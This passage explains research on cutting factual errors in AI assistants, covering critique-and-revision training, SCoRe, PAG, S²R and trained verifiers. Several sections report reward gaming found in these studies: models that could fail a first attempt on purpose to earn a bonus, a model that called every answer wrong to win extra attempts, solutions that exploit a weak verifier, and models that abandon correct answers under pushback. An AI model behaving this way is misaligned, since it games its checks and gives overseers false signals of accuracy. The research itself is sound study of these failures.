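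Scoring each claim with Kalai and colleagues' penalty would keep the threshold fixed. At a 75% threshold, each false claim would lose 3 points, so the answer with nine true claims and one false one would earn 9 − 3 = 6 points, and the answer with two true claims would earn 2. At 90%, a false claim would lose 9 points, so the first answer would earn 0 and the second would still earn 2. Developers could then choose how cautious the assistant should be, perhaps setting a higher threshold for medical questions than for film trivia. They would still need to reward relevance, because true statements on another subject would also earn points.

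Giving the assistant a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds no clear answer, a test that gives no credit for expressing uncertainty still rewards guessing.

### Error rates of deployed assistants

The assistants that people use have become more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) compares models with web search on, using prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. It reports that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model.

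The rates in the table come from the system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* and show the share of responses with at least one major error. A language model with web access identified the errors, and it agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to be better than people at spotting errors.

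| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both versions of GPT-5 also made fewer correct claims than their predecessors. The table implies that GPT-5 without reasoning made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per response than GPT-4o, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, so part of its improvement may come from saying less. The reasoning version had a much better tradeoff, with 0.5 fewer correct claims than o3 and about 0.8 fewer incorrect ones.

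OpenAI has reported further improvements since then, but its tests have changed too much for the results to be compared across reports. Aigazine, a news site, reports that the system card for GPT-5.2 gives major-error rates of 7.3% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The original GPT-5 card gave a rate of 4.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, writes that in May 2026 OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer invented claims from GPT-5.5 Instant than from GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%.

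OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to repeat the error the user flagged. These conversations are unusually difficult, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use.

The "hallucination" rate in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has received more attention. It is 4.2% for Astra, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, because the announcement says elsewhere that Astra is three times less likely to make such claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI briefly changed Astra's rate to 2% before restoring it. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card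 does not give the number of test questions.

Anthropic's published results distinguish uncertain answers from wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a set of 100 hard questions the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. Tests that count only correct answers do not show this distinction, the one that matters most to Kalai and colleagues.

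OpenAI does not attribute the fall in its assistants' factual errors to a checker. In the GPT-5 card, it says that it trained its models to browse effectively and to invent fewer facts when answering from memory, but it does not describe the reward for this. For sycophancy, by contrast, it says that it used a score for each response as a reward in training. OpenAI measured factual errors with a claim-by-claim checker much like the one Chen and colleagues used for training, so it could have rewarded accuracy this way, but whether it did is not known. GPT-5 also differed from its predecessors in many other ways, so the lower error rates are not evidence that training with a checker works. Baichuan does describe a checker in its training reward, but for a specialised medical model.

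## Training the assistant on answers revised after critique

A reward scores the assistant's answer but doesn't show what a better one would look like. Developers can get a better answer by having a model criticise the first one and rewrite it. They then fine-tune the assistant to give the rewritten answer straight away, much as the first step of InstructGPT's training teaches a model to imitate answers written by people. Once trained, the assistant doesn't need the critic, so its answers take no extra computation.

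### One prompt through Constitutional AI

In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to make an assistant less harmful without human labels of harm. They started with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, even with dangerous requests. They also wrote a "constitution", for this phase a list of 16 short principles about avoiding harm. In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

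1. The assistant agrees to help and names an app that will do it.
2. The researchers ask the assistant to identify what is harmful in its answer, using a principle from the constitution. It replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
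4. They pair the user's request with the new answer, leave out the first answer and the critique, and fine-tune a model on the pair.

Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. They also trained the model on ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the same request, and a feedback model estimates which is less harmful according to a principle. Suppose one answer to the wifi question suggests asking the neighbour for access, the other lists common passwords to try, and the feedback model gives an 80% probability that the first is less harmful. The researchers use this probability as the label when they train a preference model, their name for a reward model, to score answers. Training pushes the gap between the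 two scores towards log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the first answer. The preference model also learns from human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores more highly.

After the first phase, crowdworkers judged Anthropic's new assistant less harmful than the original helpful one, but more harmful than an assistant trained with human labels of harm. The revised answers therefore gave the new assistant a better starting point, but crowdworkers did not prefer it to the one trained with human labels until after the second phase, which used a reward model.

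Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train its Claude models since 2023, and says the approach has "evolved significantly". In January 2026 it said Claude uses a new constitution to write training conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers. Anthropic did not mention a critique step in that description.

### Revising with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking models to revise their answers without one. Small models wrote less harmful revisions if they wrote a critique first. Critiques made no noticeable difference for large models, but the researchers kept them because a critique may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

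The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even from the largest model. In one case, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In the third critique, the model said the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. In the fourth, the model objected that calling theft illegal might be too intense for young children, although no one had mentioned children.

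These mistakes did little damage because a model can refuse to help with theft without a precise account of what was wrong with its first answer. Mistakes about facts are more harmful. If a critique labels a correct date as wrong, the model may replace it with a false one, which the assistant will then learn.

Bai and colleagues designed Constitutional AI to reduce harmfulness and did not test whether revision reduced factual or logical errors. A model can usually detect instructions for stealing from the answer alone, but it may lack the information needed to detect a wrong date. The success of Constitutional AI is therefore only weak evidence that the same procedure would correct errors.

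### Critiques written by people

One way to get more reliable critiques is to have people write them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used human-written critiques of summaries of Reddit posts. They call the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

A version of GPT-3 wrote a summary of each post, and a person described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions using this feedback. The researchers asked the same model whether each revision improved the summary and took account of the feedback, and kept the revision with the highest average probability of "yes". Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen summary from the post alone.

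Human evaluators compared the revisions with the first summaries, and also checked whether each revision fixed the shortcoming that the person had described.

| Type of revision | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Human feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Human feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Simply asking for a better summary accounted for much of the improvement in overall quality. Feedback mattered more for fixing the specific problem, but more than 40% of the chosen revisions still had the shortcoming that a person had pointed out.

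After training on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the model that wrote the first summaries. Training on human-written summaries instead gave 28.9%, which is close enough to 31.3% that the difference could be due to chance. When Scheurer and colleagues had the model trained on revisions write 64 summaries and used a reward model to select the best, the rate rose to 50.8%. As in Constitutional AI, revised answers worked best when combined with a reward model.

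*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to programming errors. In one example, a program was supposed to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list but added the three lowest numbers of any kind. For the list −5, 0, 1, 2, 3, it would return −4 instead of 6. A person wrote that the program should ignore zero and negative numbers, and the corrected version removed them before adding.

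The researchers trained the assistant only on revisions that passed a set of tests, so they did not need to trust the reviser. Training on these revisions raised pass@1 by 10 percentage points on simple Python problems and worked better than training on the correct solutions supplied with the problems. Feedback written by a model instead of a person led to much lower pass rates. The reviser was also less successful when the feedback covered several bugs.

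### Using failed revisions as well

Keeping only successful revisions wastes what the failed ones could teach. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, developed a method that uses both. The assistant answers a question, receives a critique from a much larger model, and tries again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a first response, depending on its advantage:

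advantage = reward for the second answer − average reward for the first answers

Suppose one of four first answers is correct, so the baseline, their average reward, is 0.25. A correct revision has an advantage of 0.75, so training makes it more likely, while a revision that is still wrong has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If the researchers had used the average reward of the revisions as the baseline, four correct revisions would all have had an advantage of zero, and the assistant would have learned nothing from them.

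A second method trains the assistant to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's first answer was correct after training, when the model no longer received critiques. In the logic puzzles, the solver has to work out who is lying.

| Training method | Logic puzzles | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| Rewards only | 37.3% | 52.6% |
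| Learning from second answers | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Predicting critiques | 88.0% | 56.7% |

The gains over training with rewards alone were very large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Imitating only the correct revisions, as in ILF, worked less well than learning from both correct and incorrect ones. Results were also worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a bare statement of whether the first answer was correct, so the explanation itself was useful.

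### Training agents to explain their mistakes

The success of predicting critiques suggests that an assistant can benefit from learning to explain an error as well as from seeing it corrected. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* with agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Their method is Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT).

The experiments used two sets of tasks. In τ²-Bench, the agent helps airline and retail customers by using software tools and following company policy. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that meets a customer's requirements. The agent attempted each training task 16 times, and an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step. For each mistake, the expert wrote a critique and a corrected action.

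For example, an agent might change a reservation without the required check. The critique could be "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation", and the corrected action would be to carry out the check. CAFT leaves the mistake in the training example, adds a message saying that the step was wrong, and trains the agent on one of three continuations:

- the corrected action only
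- the critique only
- the critique followed by the corrected action

Zeng and colleagues compared these with a simpler method that deletes the mistake and trains the agent to take the corrected action instead. The table shows the percentage of new tasks each agent completed without critiques or help from the expert.

| Agent and task | Before training | Mistake deleted | Correction only | Critique only | Both |
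|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
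| Gemma 4 31B, τ²-Bench | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

Training on both the critique and the correction beat the simpler method in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 points. The 27-point difference for Nemotron on WebShop accounts for much of this, and the average of the other seven is 5.6. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone every time, by an average of 5 points. Some of the differences are small for tests of only 60 and 100 tasks, but they are consistent in direction.

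The critique-only agents were never trained to produce the corrected action, although a critique often implies it. For example, if the critique is that a check was missing, it is fairly clear what to do. A critique may also teach more than a single correction would, because it states a rule that applies to other cases.

On WebShop, the agents also did better by learning from their own mistakes than by copying the expert. When Zeng and colleagues trained the three smaller agents to imitate the expert's own attempts, the agents completed only 15–19% of tasks, fewer than before training. They kept searching for products without buying one. On τ²-Bench, however, imitation worked slightly better than CAFT for two of the three agents.

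Training a model only to write critiques can damage its other skills. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced this approach for mathematics and reports that it beat imitating correct answers by 4–10%. But when Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Training the model to write a corrected answer after reading a critique avoided this loss and gave better results in mathematics. CAFT reduces the risk by also training the agent on the steps it got right. When those steps were left out of training, Nemotron's score on τ²-Bench fell from 60.3% to 53.2%.

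### What the critic needs to know

On τ²-Bench, the expert could see the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions, which the agents could not. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the expert, the success rate after CAFT fell from 46.6% to 34.2% for Gemma 4 E2B, from 52.1% to 44.7% for E4B and from 60.3% to 57.7% for Nemotron. All three agents still did better than before training, but the expert's access to this information accounted for a good part of the gain.

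The same expert, Gemma 4 31B, critiqued every agent, including itself. CAFT raised Gemma's own success rate by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop, which shows that a stronger critic is not always necessary. A second round of training added a point on WebShop but removed almost all of the gain on τ²-Bench.

This differs from intrinsic self-correction because the model could consult the reference answers when it wrote its critiques. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether Gemma 4 31B could improve itself without those answers. Developers can use this method wherever they have reference answers for training, and the finished agent can work without them. Most open-ended chat requests have no reference answer.

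### Which errors the assistant can learn to avoid

A revised answer can teach the assistant to avoid an error only if the critic noticed the error and the reviser fixed it. Suppose an assistant gives 100 wrong answers, the critic finds the error in 60, and the reviser fixes 36 of those. Unless a test removes the other 64, developers would be training the assistant to repeat the errors in those answers.

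Improving the critic may not be enough to raise that number. In writing tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that a critique's value depended on which model did the revising, and that better critiques did not reliably produce better revisions. In an early test by Scheurer and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model correctly removed specified words from a sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Saunders and colleagues used one model to both critique and revise summaries, so its ability to revise is as important as its ability to find flaws.

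Revisions can also introduce new flaws. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) repeated Constitutional AI with the small model Llama 3-8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and the trained assistant sometimes ended its answers by saying goodbye over and over.

A fall in the number of errors a critic reports can overstate how much an agent has improved. In a further test, Zeng and colleagues let the expert correct the agents while they worked. On WebShop, Nemotron needed an average of 6.0 corrections per task before CAFT and 2.7 afterwards. Yet with the expert's help it completed 81% of tasks before CAFT and 75% afterwards, and the other two agents showed the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to avoid the errors the expert catches, while the errors it misses had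 become more damaging.

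## Rewarding a corrected second attempt

Fine-tuning on revised answers teaches an assistant to answer better the first time. Developers can also train it to revise its own answers. The assistant answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again, and it earns a reward if the second answer is correct. Nobody has to write or label critiques, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution.

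Huang and colleagues found that models often made their answers worse when prompted to review them, so training has to make the model fix more wrong answers or turn fewer right ones wrong.

### Why imitating corrections fails

The simplest approach is to show the model examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. After each answer, whether right or wrong, they used the same instruction to tell the model that there might be an error and ask it to correct any it found.

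The researchers built the examples in two ways. For one set, they kept the model's own revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. For the other, they paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as if the model had corrected itself. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table shows percentages of all problems.

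| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Model's own corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Own corrections, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

No version gained more than 1.8 points from the second attempt. The examples of the model's own corrections all began with a wrong answer, and the model trained on them kept changing right answers too. Adding pairs of right answers stopped this, but the model then rarely changed any answer. In the last row, it corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often copied their first answer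 unchanged.

Another problem is that the model's errors change during training, while the examples still contain the old ones. As training on paired answers continued, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from its original version but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, found the same mismatch when they trained a model to write critiques over three rounds. The third-round version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% when it critiqued the second-round model's reasoning, but only 24.8% when it critiqued its own. The mismatch also affects agents that imitate a stronger teacher, because they learn to check the teacher's work and then have to check their own. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) proposes that the student write the solution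 and the teacher then take over to check and repair it.

### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on the answers it is currently writing, but it does not stop the model from copying its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and their model learned to repeat its first answer.

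Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. The first stage maximises the average of

r(y₂) − β₂ × KL(first answers now ‖ first answers before training)

where r(y₂) is 1 if the second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its first answers have moved from their starting point. For mathematics, β₂ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary drift penalty. This holds the first attempt nearly still, so the model has to earn its reward by improving the second.

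The second stage trains both attempts and maximises the average of

r(y₁) + r(y₂) + α × ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) − β₁ × drift

where drift is the usual penalty, applied to both attempts. The term with α is a bonus for improving between attempts. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the second attempt these rewards:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
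| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The bonus could lead the model to fail on purpose at first, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the second.

In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the trained model was especially good at revising calculations and tended to write out more of the steps.

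### How much the second attempt adds

The researchers tested SCoRe on 500 MATH problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For programming, they used a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and trained it on a separate set of problems. The table again shows percentages of all problems.

| Test and training | First answer right | Second answer right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
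| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Without SCoRe, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, and with it, accuracy rose by 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. In programming, more of the improvement came from extra fixes (7.3 points) than from fewer spoiled answers (1.9 points).

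The original model is also a weak baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers raised accuracy on MATH to 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better than that, or 13 problems out of 500, and took about twice as much text. Removing the first stage lowered SCoRe's final accuracy to 61.4%, and removing the bonus lowered it to 62.6%.

SCoRe does better in a comparison that allows every method the same number of answers, the standard that Huang and colleagues applied to debate. With 32 answers per problem, a vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each corrected once by the model, raised it by 10.5 points.

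Later tests on other models found smaller benefits from SCoRe's design. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the method because the original code was not public. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this version averaged 34.8% on first attempts and 37.4% on second attempts across four mathematics tests. Plain reinforcement learning over two attempts, without SCoRe's special stages, reached 36.9%. On two other models, the plain method did very slightly better than SCoRe.

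### Rewarding correct verdicts as well

SCoRe makes the model answer twice every time, without requiring it to check whether its first answer was right. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds this check. The model solves a problem and then writes a verification that ends in a verdict. It tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct".

They first fine-tuned the model on about 3,100 examples containing up to four attempts, with more attempts for harder problems. The failed attempts came from the model itself. Training covered only the verifications and the final correct solution, so the model did not learn to imitate the mistakes.

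Ma and colleagues also had to choose which kind of verification to teach. Models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again, which can repeat the original mistake. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method accepted 91% of right answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. Checking the answer without solving the problem again accepted 83% of right answers and caught 68% of wrong ones. The researchers chose the second method, despite its lower overall accuracy, because it was less biased towards judging answers correct.

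They then compared two rewards for reinforcement learning:

- **Outcome reward:** the whole response earns 1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- **Process reward:** each solution earns 1 or −1, and so does each verdict, depending on whether it matches the truth.

Suppose the model writes a wrong solution, calls it incorrect, writes a right solution and calls it correct. Under the outcome reward, the whole response gets a reward of 1. Under the process reward, the four steps get −1, 1, 1 and 1. Training compares each step with the average for steps that follow the same sequence of rewards, so it compares this second attempt with other second attempts that follow a wrong solution the model called incorrect.

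On MATH500, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning with the outcome reward then raised it to 84.4%. The gain from fine-tuning is weak evidence about self-correction, because fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long solutions from another reasoning model gave 80.2%.

Rewarding verdicts directly did not produce better answers overall. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

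| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.3% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the process reward improved the accuracy of the verdicts more than the outcome reward did, but the outcome reward further reduced the errors that determine the final answer, such as accepting a wrong solution.

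Jiang and colleagues' method, PAG, also rewards the model's verdicts on its own answers, and lets it revise an answer only when it has judged that answer wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter model recognised 76% of its wrong answers, compared with 15% for the version trained with SCoRe. But recognising an error is of limited use if the model still cannot solve the problem, and the PAG model's final accuracy was 38.3%, less than a point above SCoRe's 37.4%.

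PAG also needed SCoRe's rule of crediting each turn only with its own reward. When Jiang and colleagues counted rewards from later turns toward the verdict, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that verdict gave it another attempt and another chance to earn a reward.

Bao and colleagues have the model write a critique and then several corrections. The critique's reward is the fraction of corrections that are right, so it earns 0.75 if three of four succeed. Unlike a reward for the verdict alone, this encourages the model to explain the problem well. The critique loses 1 if hand-written rules detect an invented error. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 78.4% on four mathematics tests, compared with 73.9% for SCoRe in the same study.

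Training on verdicts may also improve first answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for judging their own solutions correctly. Across six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model then solved 38.4% of problems, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training on answers, and used about a quarter as much text. But the ordinary training may have been a weak baseline. On MATH500, the model scored 70.9% after ordinary training and 74.7% after verdict training, while Jiang and colleagues measured it at 76.0% before either kind of training. The two groups tested the model differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

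### Holding on to a right answer

In conversation, a second attempt often follows an objection from the user, and the objection may be wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested whether SCoRe prepares a model for this. After SCoRe training, Qwen3-8B gave better first answers. But when it faced an argument against its answer, it abandoned a right answer in 12.2% of all cases, up from 10.3% before training.

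In their alternative, the model answers, argues against its answer even if that answer seems correct, judges the argument, and answers again. It earns rewards for right answers and for judging the argument correctly. It receives equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction. This training cut the share of cases in which the model abandoned a right answer to 1.0%.

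The training made the model better at resisting wrong objections but worse at accepting right ones. In a test with 17 sources of objections, the model kept its right answer against a wrong objection 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. When its answer was wrong and the objection was right, the model ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Overall accuracy after the objection still rose by about 12 points. The original model had given up nearly half of its right answers when the objection was wrong, so its high score on valid corrections came partly from a general tendency to give in to objections.

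### A verifier that learns from its better-informed self

All these methods reward outcomes, and a label that says only "wrong" does not tell a model where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) start from the observation that a model can often find a mistake when it sees a reference solution, even if it would otherwise miss it. With the reference, it only has to compare two solutions instead of solving the problem. They use this to train a separate verifier without human critiques or a stronger model:

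1. The assistant attempts a problem.
2. The verifier, which sees only the problem and the attempt, writes a verdict and feedback.
3. The same model, with the reference solution added to its prompt, acts as a teacher and gives its own probabilities for the words of the feedback.
4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is

loss = D( V(x, y) ‖ V*(x, y, s) ) + λ × verdict loss

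V(x, y) is the verifier's probability distribution over possible feedback on attempt y at problem x. V*(x, y, s) is the teacher's distribution when the teacher is also given the reference solution s. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The verdict loss comes from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and λ is the weight on that loss.

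The verifier trains on feedback it writes itself, for the same reason that SCoRe's model trains on its own answers. When Wu and Raghunathan fine-tuned a verifier to copy the teacher's feedback, the assistant's results did not improve.

After training, the verifier works without reference solutions. If it rejects an attempt, the assistant revises it using the verifier's feedback. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or 20 rounds have passed.

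In one problem, a sequence begins with the integers from 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The assistant assumed that the sequence settles at the simple average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010, but the correct answer is 1347. An untrained verifier accepted the solution, but the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption.

### Results on hard problems

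Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both assistant and verifier. They chose test problems that the assistant had either never solved in 32 tries ("hardest") or solved less than 20% of the time ("hard"). The table shows accuracy on science questions.

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
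| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The gain over the untrained verifier is very large, and the comparison is fair because both versions used the same loop. The comparison with larger models is less fair because they answered once, while the small model could revise its answer up to 20 times.

Gains in mathematics were smaller. The trained verifier raised accuracy on hard problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. On the hardest problems, accuracy reached 5.5%, up to twice the figure with an untrained verifier. A trained verifier with only 4 billion parameters did almost as well on the hard problems (26.4%), so the verifier can be smaller than the assistant.

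Rewarding a verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Adding a reward from a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's feedback, had little effect, although Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier instead of a specially trained model.

They also measured the value of the feedback separately by replacing every verdict with the correct one. On hard problems, feedback from an untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over just saying that the solution appeared to be wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Explaining the error therefore helps even when the verdict is always correct.

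### Rising scores with stalled accuracy

With an untrained verifier, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. The assistant was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored higher.

Such mistakes are more damaging because the loop stops as soon as the verifier accepts a solution, even a wrong one. Suppose the assistant cannot solve a problem and the verifier accepts 20% of its wrong solutions. After ten rounds, the chance that the verifier has accepted one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so revision would appear to be working to someone who looked only at the verdicts.

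*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes the same trap in systems where one model solves competition problems and another grades the solutions. To escape the trap, a model takes a doubtful statement from the solution and tries to prove both the statement and its opposite in a fresh context, where the earlier argument cannot influence it.

When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct. Its accepted solutions also became more likely to be correct over the rounds.

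The feedback was still imperfect. In a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its explanation gave 140 hours as both the wrong elapsed time and the right one, so it was of little use to an assistant.

### Training the assistant inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to improve the assistant, a procedure they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The assistant answers, receives the verifier's feedback and revises, and it earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one. The verifier stays fixed and does not determine the reward, so the assistant gains nothing by getting it to accept a wrong solution.

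The researchers started with an assistant that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. The table shows the accuracy of its first attempts, before any feedback.

| Problems | Before | After training in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Hard | 36.7% | 47.7% |

Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps gave no improvement. With the verifier's help at test time, the assistant trained in the loop eventually solved 27.3% of the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the one given more ordinary training.

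Surprisingly, first attempts improved even though the reward depended on the last one. This is probably because feedback lets the assistant learn from problems it would otherwise always fail. As *MulFeRL* (2026) notes, GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. A single correct revision makes the rewards differ, and learning from that revision may improve the assistant's later first attempts.

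The trained verifier was not essential for this benefit. In another version, the assistant wrote its own feedback during training and never saw a reference solution. The table combines the hard and hardest problems.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the assistant's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
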